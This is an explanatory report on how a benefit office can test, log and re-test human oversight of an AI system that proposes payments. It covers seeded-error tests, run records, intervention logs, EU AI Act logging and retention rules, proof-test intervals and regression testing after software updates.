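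Airports plant fake threats in live work with little danger. The software adds a weapon to the X-ray image of a bag that is almost certainly harmless, and tells the screener it was a test once she reports it. If she misses it, no weapon gets on the plane. Altering a real family's proposal is different, because the family is harmed if the change is missed.

The benefit office can follow the airports by adding invented applicants to the queue and leaving real proposals alone. Before the first live test, it has to show on the copy that invented cases never reach the bank, the housing department or the official statistics. If one reaches the bank anyway, the office will have sent a payment order for somebody who doesn't exist, which is embarrassing but doesn't leave a child without support.

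AESIA's advice would still rule this out, since it makes no exception for invented cases. The advice isn't legally binding, and the reason for it applies much less when no real person's case is wrong. A careful live test seems justified in a benefit office once the tests on the copy have succeeded. A hospital should be much more cautious about planting a wrong insulin dose, even for an invented patient, because a nurse who hurries to deal with it may leave a real patient waiting.

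The office should also check that the test meets the EDPS condition about operator performance. If planted errors make caseworkers so wary that their false-alarm rate on real cases rises from 1% to 2%, they reject nine or ten more correct proposals a week. The office should compare decisions on real cases before and during the test, and stop planting errors if the false alarms outweigh the extra errors caught.

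### Behaviour under observation

People who know they are being tested may try harder, and the test would then measure their best work. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which video recording improved people's detection of targets overall but didn't remove the low-prevalence effect. Participants still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

This makes a bad result more informative than a good one. If caseworkers miss half of the errors when they know they are being tested, they are unlikely to catch more in their everyday work. Catching 90% of the errors in such a test is weaker evidence of how well they do day to day. The opposite can be true of volunteers in an online experiment, who have less at stake than an official deciding a real family's income and may take less care.

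Keeping tests secret would solve part of the problem but do too much harm. Staff who discover an unannounced test may suspect that every odd case is a trap, or stop reporting their own mistakes. Telling staff that tests will happen within a period of several months avoids deceiving them, and few people can stay unusually careful for that long.

The office can also check how closely the test matched normal work. It can compare the hit rate on planted errors with the hit rate on real errors from its weekly sample, although collecting enough real errors will take many weeks. Comparing working times is quicker. If caseworkers spent nine minutes on each case during the test and normally spend six, the office should repeat the test at the normal pace before relying on the result.

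## What a test should leave on record

An office can compare the pace of a test with the pace of ordinary work only if it has recorded both. For this and most other checks, it needs three kinds of record. A *test plan* sets out in advance what the testers will do and which results will count as a pass. A *run record* describes a single attempt, such as one override from one account, and how it ended. An *intervention log* lists what overseers do in real cases, including their overrides, reversals, stops and escalations.

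The office should keep these records apart but be able to link them. If testers add 50 invented applicants with planted errors to the ordinary queue, the caseworkers' corrections will also end up in the intervention log. Those entries need a mark that caseworkers can't see. Otherwise the month's figures will overstate how many families the office helped.

### Setting the pass marks in advance

A test should leave a dated plan, written beforehand, that states what counts as a pass. Any later change to the plan should have its own date and reason. Otherwise, if the screen shows 538 euros after an override while the payment file still contains 412, the tester can decide afterwards that the screen was what mattered. The plan also helps an auditor find missing results. If it lists 120 combinations of function, profile and case state and the folder holds 117 run records, the auditor knows to ask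 about the other three.

The ICO expects the plan to cover the testing criteria and the checks that keep errors within tolerance, as well as the sample and target mentioned earlier. It also expects organisations to report the results to senior management. The IAPP says an organisational chart does not count as evidence of oversight and lists what would: the named reviewer, her authority to decide, the trigger for stepping in, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The office can write the first four into its plan, but the last has to come from run records and the log.

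### A failed override, field by field

A run record should let someone who wasn't there repeat the test and judge the result. In the example below, a caseworker's override from 412 to 538 euros should have taken effect at once, because the office lets caseworkers raise an amount by up to 200 euros on their own. Each evidence file has a *hash*, a short code that a program computes from the file and that changes if anyone alters it.

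| Field | Entry | What a later reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Run and plan | Run 37 of 120, 3 November 2026; plan of 26 October | Whether the run was part of the plan |
| Versions | Copy of the office's system: case software 4.2.1, AI model of 14 September, caseworker screen 12 | Whether the office still uses what the tester tested |
| Access profile | New account with only the caseworker's role | Whether an ordinary caseworker would get the same result |
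| Case state | Open and unpaid; proposal 412 euros, correct amount 538; system running normally | Whether the result applies to a case that caused trouble later |
| Steps | Open the case, replace 412 with 538, enter the reason "second child", save, produce the payment file | Whether the same steps lead to the same result |
| Expected result | 538 in the case record, payment file and letter, without approval | Whether the software or the expectation was wrong |
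| Observed result | Screen: "saved", 538. Payment file: 412. The change is waiting for a supervisor | Whether "failed" is the right verdict |
| Times | Override saved 10:04:10; payment file produced 18:00:00; record completed 18:12 | The order of events, and whether the tester wrote the record at the time |
| Tester | Employee of another office who had no part in building or configuring the software | Whether the tester had an interest in a pass |
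| Evidence files | Screen recording, payment file and log extract, each with its hash | Whether the files support the observed result and are unaltered |
| Defect | The software compares the 200-euro limit with the new amount (538) instead of the increase (126) | Which other cases the fault could affect |
| Repair | Provider supplied version 4.2.2 on 6 November | Whether the repair deals with the cause |
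| Retest | Run 121, 10 November: 538 in the payment file. An increase of 200 euros took effect and one of 201 waited for approval | Whether there is evidence that the repair worked |

The same steps would have succeeded from a supervisor's account, which has no 200-euro limit, so a record without the access profile would be of little use. The version matters because the fault may already have affected real families. If the office had been using version 4.2.1 for three weeks, caseworkers' real overrides from those weeks would probably be stuck too. The office would have to find them in the intervention log and pay the arrears.

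When a test fails, testers should keep its record and file the retest as a new one. A folder with 120 passes and no failures may mean that the software is good or that the tests were too easy.

Most of the thirteen fields can be filled in automatically, which saves the tester a lot of typing over 120 runs. The versions and the tester stay the same for a whole series, and the software can record the times. A run that passes also needs no entries for defect, repair or retest.

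### Logging interventions in daily work

The draft standard ISO/IEC 24970 offers a usable pattern for the intervention log. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a log entry can include a timestamp, a source, a code for the event type, the data itself and a severity level. One example it gives of an event is a "user override event". In the benefit office, an entry might read "10 November, 10:04:10, caseworker 3, override, case 20718, 412 to 538, second child in file, version 4.2.2".

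AESIA recommends that the system record both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took. If the record contained only the final 538, nobody could tell later whether the caseworker had corrected the system or agreed with it. The ICO also expects a log of the reasons for each override and of what reviewers considered when making their final decisions.

Having to give a reason might discourage overrides, so the office could also ask caseworkers to write a sentence explaining every twentieth acceptance, or nearly 50 a week. The auditor could then compare how carefully they explain overrides and acceptances.

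Some useful interventions leave no trace in a log of overrides. A caseworker who disregards the proposal, works from the file and arrives at the same amount looks the same in the log as one who clicked "accept". If she corrects a misread rent and the system then proposes the right amount, the log may show only an acceptance, although she prevented an error. The log must therefore also record each time a caseworker corrects an input or opens a proposal.

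Testers should also test the log. They can use each function once on the copy and check that exactly one entry appears, with the right person, amounts and time. They need to compare the clocks of the connected systems too. In the earlier test of the stop function, the last payments reached the bank 15 seconds after the screen showed "stopped". If the bank's clock had been 15 seconds slow, the two times would have matched and hidden the fault. The ISO/IEC draft requires timestamps to be accurate enough for the type of event.

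The draft also requires the technical documentation to specify how the system handles failures, such as a log running out of memory. A tester can fill the log's storage on the copy and then try an override and a stop. Both should still work and produce a warning, because if the system refused an override to keep the log complete, a family would be left with the wrong amount.

### What the law and the standards require

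EU law is much less specific. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its operation. aai-institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

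Under the Act's *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), logs for remote biometric identification must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act sets no such minimum for benefit systems. If caseworkers enter their overrides in the office's own case software, the AI system's log might satisfy Article 12 and still contain only the system's proposals.

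Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under their control, so an office whose system runs on the provider's servers may have no log to keep. Article 13(3)(f) requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. The office should read that description before it signs the contract.

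The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the provider's technical documentation must contain, including an assessment of the human oversight measures, the system's version and a basic description of the user interface. The documentation must also contain test logs and all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons". Article 18 requires the provider to keep this documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service.

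Article 26 places no matching duty on deployers, and none of these articles entitles the office to see the provider's test reports, so the office has to ask for them in the contract. AESIA's oversight guide also leaves out test results. The 32 documents it lists for providers and deployers are requirements, manuals and governance procedures.

The Digital Omnibus left most of this unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up version of the Act, shows no changes to the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26(6). The contents of Annex IV also stay the same, but small mid-cap companies may now provide them in a simplified form, as smaller companies already could. An office buying from one of these companies may need to ask for more detail.

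The amended text also gives public offices with older systems more time. Under the Council of the EU (2026) version, the high-risk rules apply to a system already in service before 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. But if the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. The benefit office may therefore have until 2030 instead of 2027. Waiting that long would be unwise, because nobody can create a reliable log of 2027 in 2030.

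Standards may eventually make Article 12 more concrete. In May 2026 the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC submitted a draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, for enquiry. It cites ISO/IEC 24970 in a way that makes at least part of it a requirement. The European draft's contents list has headings for events that help deployers monitor a system and for continual reassessment of what to log, but none for overrides. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 does have a heading for logging triggered by human oversight. AESIA's December 2025 guide describes prEN 18229-1 as covering human oversight, but that topic is now in part 3.

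### From records to a claim of effectiveness

Suppose the office tells its auditor that caseworkers' overrides reduce payment errors. Its records can support that claim if they establish four premises:

1. The override function worked, so the caseworker's amount took effect everywhere it should.
2. It worked from an ordinary caseworker's account.
3. It worked in the version that the office uses now.
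4. Caseworkers used it correctly, which here means that they corrected more errors than they introduced.

Run records can establish the first three, as long as the recorded version is still current. Showing that caseworkers used the function correctly requires a seeded-error test or real cases that someone has decided afresh. The intervention log alone can't show this, however many or few entries it has.

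In a hypothetical week, the log contains 50 overrides, each with a time, a reason and both amounts. The function worked for the right people in the right version, and every override took effect the same day. An inspector who checked only that the entries were complete would find nothing to criticise, even though all 50 overrides replaced a correct amount with a wrong one. Since the caseworkers also missed the system's own 50 errors, 100 families get the wrong amount instead of 50. The auditor could discover the wrong overrides by working out the correct amounts for ten of them, which takes little more than three hours.

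In another week, the override log is empty although the system made 1,000 proposals. At its usual error rate of 5%, some of them were almost certainly wrong. The caseworkers may have missed the errors, been afraid to act, or corrected the inputs instead. The override function or the log may also have stopped working, which a tester can check within minutes by overriding the proposal for an invented applicant.

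Suppose both still work, and a supervisor then decides 100 of the week's cases from scratch and finds that the system's proposals were correct in all 100. At 95% confidence, the week could still contain up to about 28 wrong proposals. The supervisor would have good reason to think the system had improved, but not that the caseworkers had nothing to correct.

The log is more useful for challenging a claim. If caseworkers caught 40 of 50 planted errors in a test, an ordinary week with 50 wrong proposals should produce roughly 40 corrections. If the log shows only six, including corrected inputs, the office shouldn't rely on the test result until it can explain the difference.

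### Staff surveillance and personal data

A log detailed enough for these checks can also be used to monitor staff. It shows how long each caseworker had a file open, how often they disagreed with the system and perhaps when they took a break. If caseworkers expect the log to be used in their appraisals, some will stop overriding the system's proposals.

The ICO expects organisations to be able to review decisions again or overturn them, for example if there is "one rogue human reviewer". If the log left out names altogether, the office would not know whose decisions to review. It could instead give each caseworker a code and let only the auditor hold the list matching codes to names. The log would record each use of the list and the reason for it, and managers would see only totals for the whole office.

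In a team of four, a manager could still identify people by comparing the log with the holiday calendar, so the office should also promise in writing not to use override counts in appraisals.

According to the European Commission's page on Article 26, employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. It isn't clear whether this covers caseworkers, who use the system but are not the people it assesses. Either way, the office should tell caseworkers what the log records, because data protection law requires it to inform people about the data it collects on them.

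That law protects applicants too. Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, in the amended wording on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, data protection law applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act. A log entry needs only a case number, two amounts and a short reason. The children's names and a copy of the lease are already in the case file, so the log can omit them. Most test runs use invented applicants, so their records avoid the problem. If a seeded-error test uses real closed cases, its screenshots need the same protection as the case files.

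### How long to keep the records

datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. For the benefit office, six months is probably too short. A family that receives 412 euros instead of 538 may complain after nine months, and without the log nobody could tell whether the system had proposed 412 or a caseworker had entered it. But keeping every click for ten years would be hard to justify, because data protection law allows storage only for as long as the purpose requires.

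The office could therefore keep different records for different periods. After six months, it might delete the times at which caseworkers opened files, but keep the amounts and reasons until the deadlines for appeals and audits have passed. Run records contain little personal data, so the office can keep them for as long as it may have to defend decisions made with that version of the system. Before it deletes anything, it should save the monthly totals and the results of its samples. Otherwise, in 2032 it might still have a test report from 2027 but no evidence of how caseworkers used the function.

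### Records written after the event

Some late entries are legitimate. A supervisor who stops a payment run at 10:01:40 may be too busy to record the reason until 15:00. The entry should then show both times. The ISO/IEC draft also allows people to create log entries by hand, including entries for overrides, so an entry in the log doesn't prove that a machine recorded the event as it happened.

Someone who backdates a run record already knows the result and can write an expected result to match it, which is the kind of after-the-fact justification that Langer and colleagues warn about. A signature and a date offer little protection, because anyone can write an earlier date. It is safer to send the auditor a hash of the day's records every evening. If anyone changes the records later, they will no longer match the hash.

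The administrator should be unable to edit or delete log entries, and a tester can check this by trying both from the administrator's account. To correct a mistake, staff add a new entry and leave the old one visible.

These precautions can't prevent somebody from entering a false or meaningless reason at the time. If 50 overrides all have the reason "checked the file", the auditor has to open some of the files. If the office finds it has no record of a test, it should run the test again instead of reconstructing the result from memory. Repeating the test for a single caseworker's override takes about five minutes.

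## When the tests must be repeated

A run record shows that an override worked in one version of the software on one day. Since then, the provider may have changed the screen, a caseworker may have left, or a password that the stop function needs may have expired. An office can repeat its tests on fixed dates to catch faults that can appear at any time, or whenever something changes to catch faults caused by the change.

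### Testing by the calendar

The reasoning behind fixed test dates comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective equipment such as shutdown valves. A valve that closes only in an emergency can be stuck for months without anyone noticing, so engineers check for such hidden faults with periodic *proof tests*.

Suppose hidden faults arise at a constant rate r, and testers check the function at intervals of T and repair at once whatever they find. The probability of a fault in any one interval is about rT. The fault may begin early or late, so on average it lasts for half the interval. The function is therefore unavailable for a share of the time of about

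U = rT/2.

If the benefit office's stop function develops one hidden fault in five years, r is 0.2 a year. The function would then be broken about 10% of the time with yearly tests and about 2.5% with quarterly tests.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the formula more exactly. With a constant rate, the probability that the function has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−rt). Averaged over the interval, this gives

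U = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT),

which is close to rT/2 when rT is small. For yearly tests of the stop function the exact figure is 9.4%.

Most of these tests will find no fault. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, a component passes about 56 yearly tests before the first failure. The office's stop function would pass about 20 quarterly tests in a row on average, so four years of clean results are no reason to stop testing.

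An office can also calculate the test interval from the unavailability it will tolerate. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* quotes IEC 61511, a process-industry safety standard that requires companies to set the frequency by this kind of calculation. If the benefit office accepts 1% unavailability, T is 2 × 0.01/0.2, or a tenth of a year, so it has to test the stop function about every five weeks.

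The fault rate, r, is hard to estimate. A single fault in five years of records is compatible with a true rate from one in 200 years to slightly more than one a year. With yearly tests, the function would be broken 0.3% of the time at the lowest rate and 40% of the time at the highest. The formula is therefore better for comparing test intervals than for predicting how often the stop button will fail.

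Lundteigen and Rausand add repairs to the total by multiplying the failure rate by the average repair time, so a provider that takes a month to fix the stop function adds about 1.7 percentage points. They leave this out if the equipment stays in a safe state during the repair. The office could avoid this addition by suspending the system until the stop function works again.

The formula also assumes that a test finds every fault. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls this assumption overly optimistic for many applications, because deliberately upsetting a running process is often impractical or dangerous. The trade article *Safety* defines a test's *coverage* as the share of hidden dangerous faults it can find, and gives 70% as an example.

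Partial tests can make a safety device more available, but they don't replace full tests. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a valve that develops 0.016 dangerous faults a year and can be fully tested only every four years, during a shutdown. With full tests alone, the valve is unavailable 3.2% of the time on average. Moving it part of the way every three months finds the types of fault that account for 0.009 of the 0.016, and reduces the unavailability to 1.5%. Even hourly partial tests could not reduce it below 1.4%, because the other faults can be found only at the shutdown.

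In the benefit office, a partial test consists of pressing stop on the copy and watching the screen. In a full test, the tester also follows the payments to the simulated bank and tries the system's credentials. If a quarterly partial test finds 70% of faults and a yearly full test finds the rest, the stop function is unavailable 4.75% of the time, with 1.75% due to faults the partial test finds and 3% due to those only the full test finds.

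HSE restricts the formula to functions that people need no more than about once a year. The stop function and the emergency account probably qualify, but overrides happen every day. If the override button stops responding, a caseworker will report it within the hour. But an override that shows 538 euros on the screen but pays 412 can go unnoticed for months, however often caseworkers use the function. The office can catch this error by having a program compare every override with the payment file before the file goes to the bank.

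### Faults that arrive with updates

If an override worked on Monday and fails on Tuesday, the most likely reason is that somebody changed something in between. Software doesn't wear out at a fairly constant rate, as corroding metal does.

Suppose the provider updates the software every quarter, and each update has a 5% chance of breaking the override. This still makes one fault in five years on average, and with quarterly tests the formula still gives 2.5%. But if the office tests the day after each update and repairs any fault at once, the override is broken for only 0.05% of the time. If it does the same number of tests but runs each one the day before the next update, the override is broken for 4.9% of the time. An office can avoid any fault its tests can detect by testing each update on a copy of the system before installing it.

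Testing just after changes works only if somebody notices every change. The emergency account's password may expire on a date that nobody wrote down, or the only deputy on the escalation list may retire. Caseworkers' habits can also change gradually, with no event to trigger a test. Periodic tests catch some of what the list of changes leaves out. HSE's guidance for inspectors includes both periodic testing for hidden faults and management of change, which covers control of access to software functions.

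Some rules require a repeat only when something has changed. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a September 2026 US military memorandum on counter-drone systems forbids the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This makes sense for a design review, since a second team reading the same documents will seldom learn much, but it would be a poor rule for testing whether a stop button still works.

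### Which change calls for which test

*Regression testing* means repeating earlier tests after a change to check whether anything that worked has broken. NASA's *Incomplete software regression testing* lists changes to interfaces and configurations among the reasons to do it, and warns that even small changes can cause unexpected behaviour elsewhere in a system. NASA describes using a *change-impact analysis* to choose the tests by working out which areas a change could affect.

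For human oversight, the analysis has to include the people as well as the code. The table is a starting point for the benefit office.

| Change | Results that may no longer hold | Tests that can run automatically | Tests that need people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button or screen layout | Time an override takes; hit rate | Each function, from the click to the payment file | Timed overrides; comparison of the old and new screens |
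| Workflow order | Influence of the proposal on decisions; time to escalation | Whether the proposal stays hidden until the caseworker saves her own figure | Seeded-error test with a group that sees no proposals |
| Access profiles | Who can use which function | The whole profile matrix; approval limits | Interviews, if people's authority has changed too |
| Model version | System's error rate; hit rate; quality of escalations | Proposals for closed cases with known amounts; overrides after the nightly recalculation | Seeded-error test with the new model's typical mistakes |
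| Decision threshold for escalation | Missed and needless escalations; waiting times | Closed cases just above and below the new limit; a simulated queue | Supervisor's accuracy at the new workload |
| Caseload | Hit rate; staffing plan; time to halt | Stop function during a larger payment run | Seeded-error test at the new pace; a day without the system |
| Staff | Hit rate; fallback; escalation chain | Roles and deputies against the current staff list | Drills with the new colleague; a real absence |

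Repeating the tests for all 120 combinations in the profile matrix takes a person ten hours, but a script can run them overnight. *Regression Testing with GenAI*, from the US defence software site Code.mil, describes a common arrangement in which some automated tests run at every change to the code and a broader set runs when the change is merged into the main version.

A script can miss problems that caseworkers would have, however. It usually finds a button by its internal name, so it can press an override button that lies below the edge of the caseworker's screen. It also isn't affected by fatigue or worry about an appraisal, so its results are very little evidence of what the caseworkers would do.

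A new model can invalidate a seeded-error test even if the caseworkers' screen stays the same. Suppose the old model often missed a child and the new one more often misreads rents. A 70% hit rate on missed children then measures how well caseworkers catch an error that has become rare. If the new model instead cuts errors from 50 a week to ten, caseworkers may miss a larger share of those that remain, because of the low-prevalence effect. The office may still be better off, but it can't assume that the old hit rate applies.

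Staff changes matter most in a small team. When one of four caseworkers is replaced, a quarter of the team has not taken the test. The new caseworker's training could include the same seeded errors, which would test her without taking up her colleagues' time.

### One moved button

Suppose the provider releases version 13 of the caseworker's screen, which moves the override button from beside the proposed amount into a menu called "More actions". The escalation button moves into the same menu, while "Accept" stays where it was. The other profiles have their own screens, which don't change.

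The office installs the new version on its copy, and a script runs the whole matrix overnight. The override passes, with 538 euros in the payment file, and so do 118 other combinations. Only one combination fails. A caseworker can't escalate a locked case, because the new menu won't open while a colleague is working on the file. A tester who repeated only the override test would have missed this failure.

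After the provider repairs the menu, two caseworkers try the new screen for an hour. On the first case, they need 50 and 70 seconds to find the override. By the tenth, each needs eight seconds, compared with five on the old screen. The office had set a limit of 30 extra seconds, so the override's new position passes once people are used to it.

The office's caseworkers may not think to override when "Accept" is the only button in view. In their last seeded-error test, they caught 35 of 50 errors (70%). Repeating that test in full would take 100 hours and would have only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a fall to 50%.

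A direct comparison of the two screens takes less time. The four caseworkers decide 200 closed cases, half on each screen, with 25 wrong proposals in each half. This takes 20 hours. Suppose they catch 18 of the 25 wrong proposals on the old screen and only ten on the new one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 54 percentage points, so it is fairly clear that they catch fewer on the new screen, but very uncertain how many fewer. The office asks the provider to put the button back beside the amount. It then repeats only the script and the hour with two caseworkers.

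Few offices would have the staff time to do this after every change. If the provider released an update every two weeks, 26 comparisons would take 520 hours a year, and 26 full tests would take 2,600, half the time the office spends on all its applications. Langer and colleagues mention system updates and staff changes as possible occasions for empirical tests, but they don't specify how often to test or whether evidence of non-compliance should trigger a new checklist review.

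The benefit office could reserve tests with people for changes that affect what caseworkers see before they decide, how much effort it takes to disagree, or which errors the system makes. Correcting a spelling mistake in the help text would need only the script. The office should also run a test when there is evidence of a problem, without waiting for the next quarter, for example if a family complains that it received 412 euros after a caseworker had entered 538.

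Small changes can add up, though. Ten updates that each add four seconds to an override add 40 seconds in total, although none would seem to need a test on its own. The office should therefore compare each new version with the one its caseworkers last tested, even if several others came in between.

The intervention log can provide an inexpensive warning that the tests need repeating. Suppose caseworkers normally correct about 35 proposals a week, but after an update the number stays near 20 for a month. If the weekly sample shows that the system still makes as many errors as before, the office has good reason to pay for a full test.

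### What the rules require

European guidance on public-sector systems sets no timetable. The EDPS checklist includes re-evaluating the oversight protocol whenever the system is updated, because a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete. Such a change can also make earlier test results obsolete.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a *substantial modification* (Article 43(4)). In this assessment, the provider establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system goes on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose.

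Human oversight is one of those requirements, so an unplanned layout change that made overriding much harder could count as a substantial modification. The same change might not count if the provider had planned for it in the first assessment. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. Under Article 25, a deployer who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations, so the office has good reason to ask a lawyer before reconfiguring the system itself.

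The definition is too narrow to serve as the office's rule for repeating tests because it covers only changes to the AI system. A larger caseload or a new supervisor could also make an old hit rate invalid.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires testers to check that changes made after the initial operational tests haven't degraded critical safety features, using automated tools whenever feasible. Testers must also identify any new *operating state*, which the department may then require them to test separately. Changes to the ways a system can move between states may require a new test of the whole system.

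If the benefit office's provider adds a fifth case state, "waiting for documents", the profile matrix grows from 120 combinations to 150. The office could test only the 30 new ones if nothing else has changed. But if a case can now go from "waiting" to "paid" without passing through "open", a payment might go out before anyone can override it, so the office should run the whole matrix again.

The directive also requires monitoring for changes in the system's design or operational environment that call for more tests. A substantial change to an autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings can require senior officials to approve the weapon again, both before development and before use.

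This text dates from January 2023 and may no longer be current. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, US senator Gallego (2026) expressed concern about a revision that would compress testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Anyone who relies on the directive's testing rules should check whether a new version has replaced them.

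Monitoring may not happen even when written rules require it. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, and three did not know whether their system would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample.

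Medical-device rules come closest to addressing the problem of the moved button. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on software validation, quoted in Elsmar's *Software Validation After a Change*, calls for re-establishing a program's validation status after even a small change. The developer analyses how the change affects the whole system, then runs regression tests on unchanged parts that it could have affected.

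Under the agency's 2016 guidance on human factors, a company that modifies a device analyses which user tasks the change affects, and it can limit new validation tests with users to those tasks. If a new insulin pump screen moves the pause button, the company can test pausing without retesting battery changes. The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. The benefit office has only four caseworkers, so the provider, who could recruit caseworkers from several offices, would have to run a test of that size.

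### Updates the office never sees

The office can repeat tests after a change only if it knows about the change. If the AI model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can replace it while the office's own software keeps the same version number. Caseworkers would see the same screen as before, and the office's run records would still look current.

The contract is the obvious place to prevent this. The White House memorandum tells US national security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A benefit office has much less bargaining power, but it could ask for a version number for every component, notice of each update, and two weeks to test the new version on its own copy of the system. AESIA's guide already says that deployers should run acceptance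 tests and that the provider's work continues once the system is in use.

The word "materially" could cause trouble in such a contract, because it would let the provider decide which changes are large enough to report. A provider may honestly regard a new confidence calculation as a minor improvement, even though it could double the number of cases in the supervisor's queue. The contract would be safer if it required notice of every change and let the office decide which ones to test.

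The office can also look for unannounced changes itself. Every night, a script could submit the same 100 invented applications and compare the proposed amounts and confidence figures with those of the night before. If a new model gives a different amount in 2% of cases, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 100 amounts will change. With 200 applications, the chance is 98%. Some AI systems give slightly different answers to identical inputs, so the office first has to measure how much the results normally vary. It should also keep the applications secret from the provider, who might otherwise tune the system to them.

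This method shows only that something has changed, not whether the new model is better or worse. It also misses changes that affect only kinds of families not represented in the invented applications. The script reads only amounts, so it can't detect a redesigned screen, but a nightly comparison of screenshots could.

If an update repairs a security hole that criminals are already using, waiting two weeks to test it before installation would leave applicants' data exposed. For urgent repairs, the office could install the update the same day, run the automated tests that night and have two caseworkers try the functions the next morning. The provider would also need to keep the previous version available, so that the office could go back to it if the override had stopped working and the old version was still safe to use.
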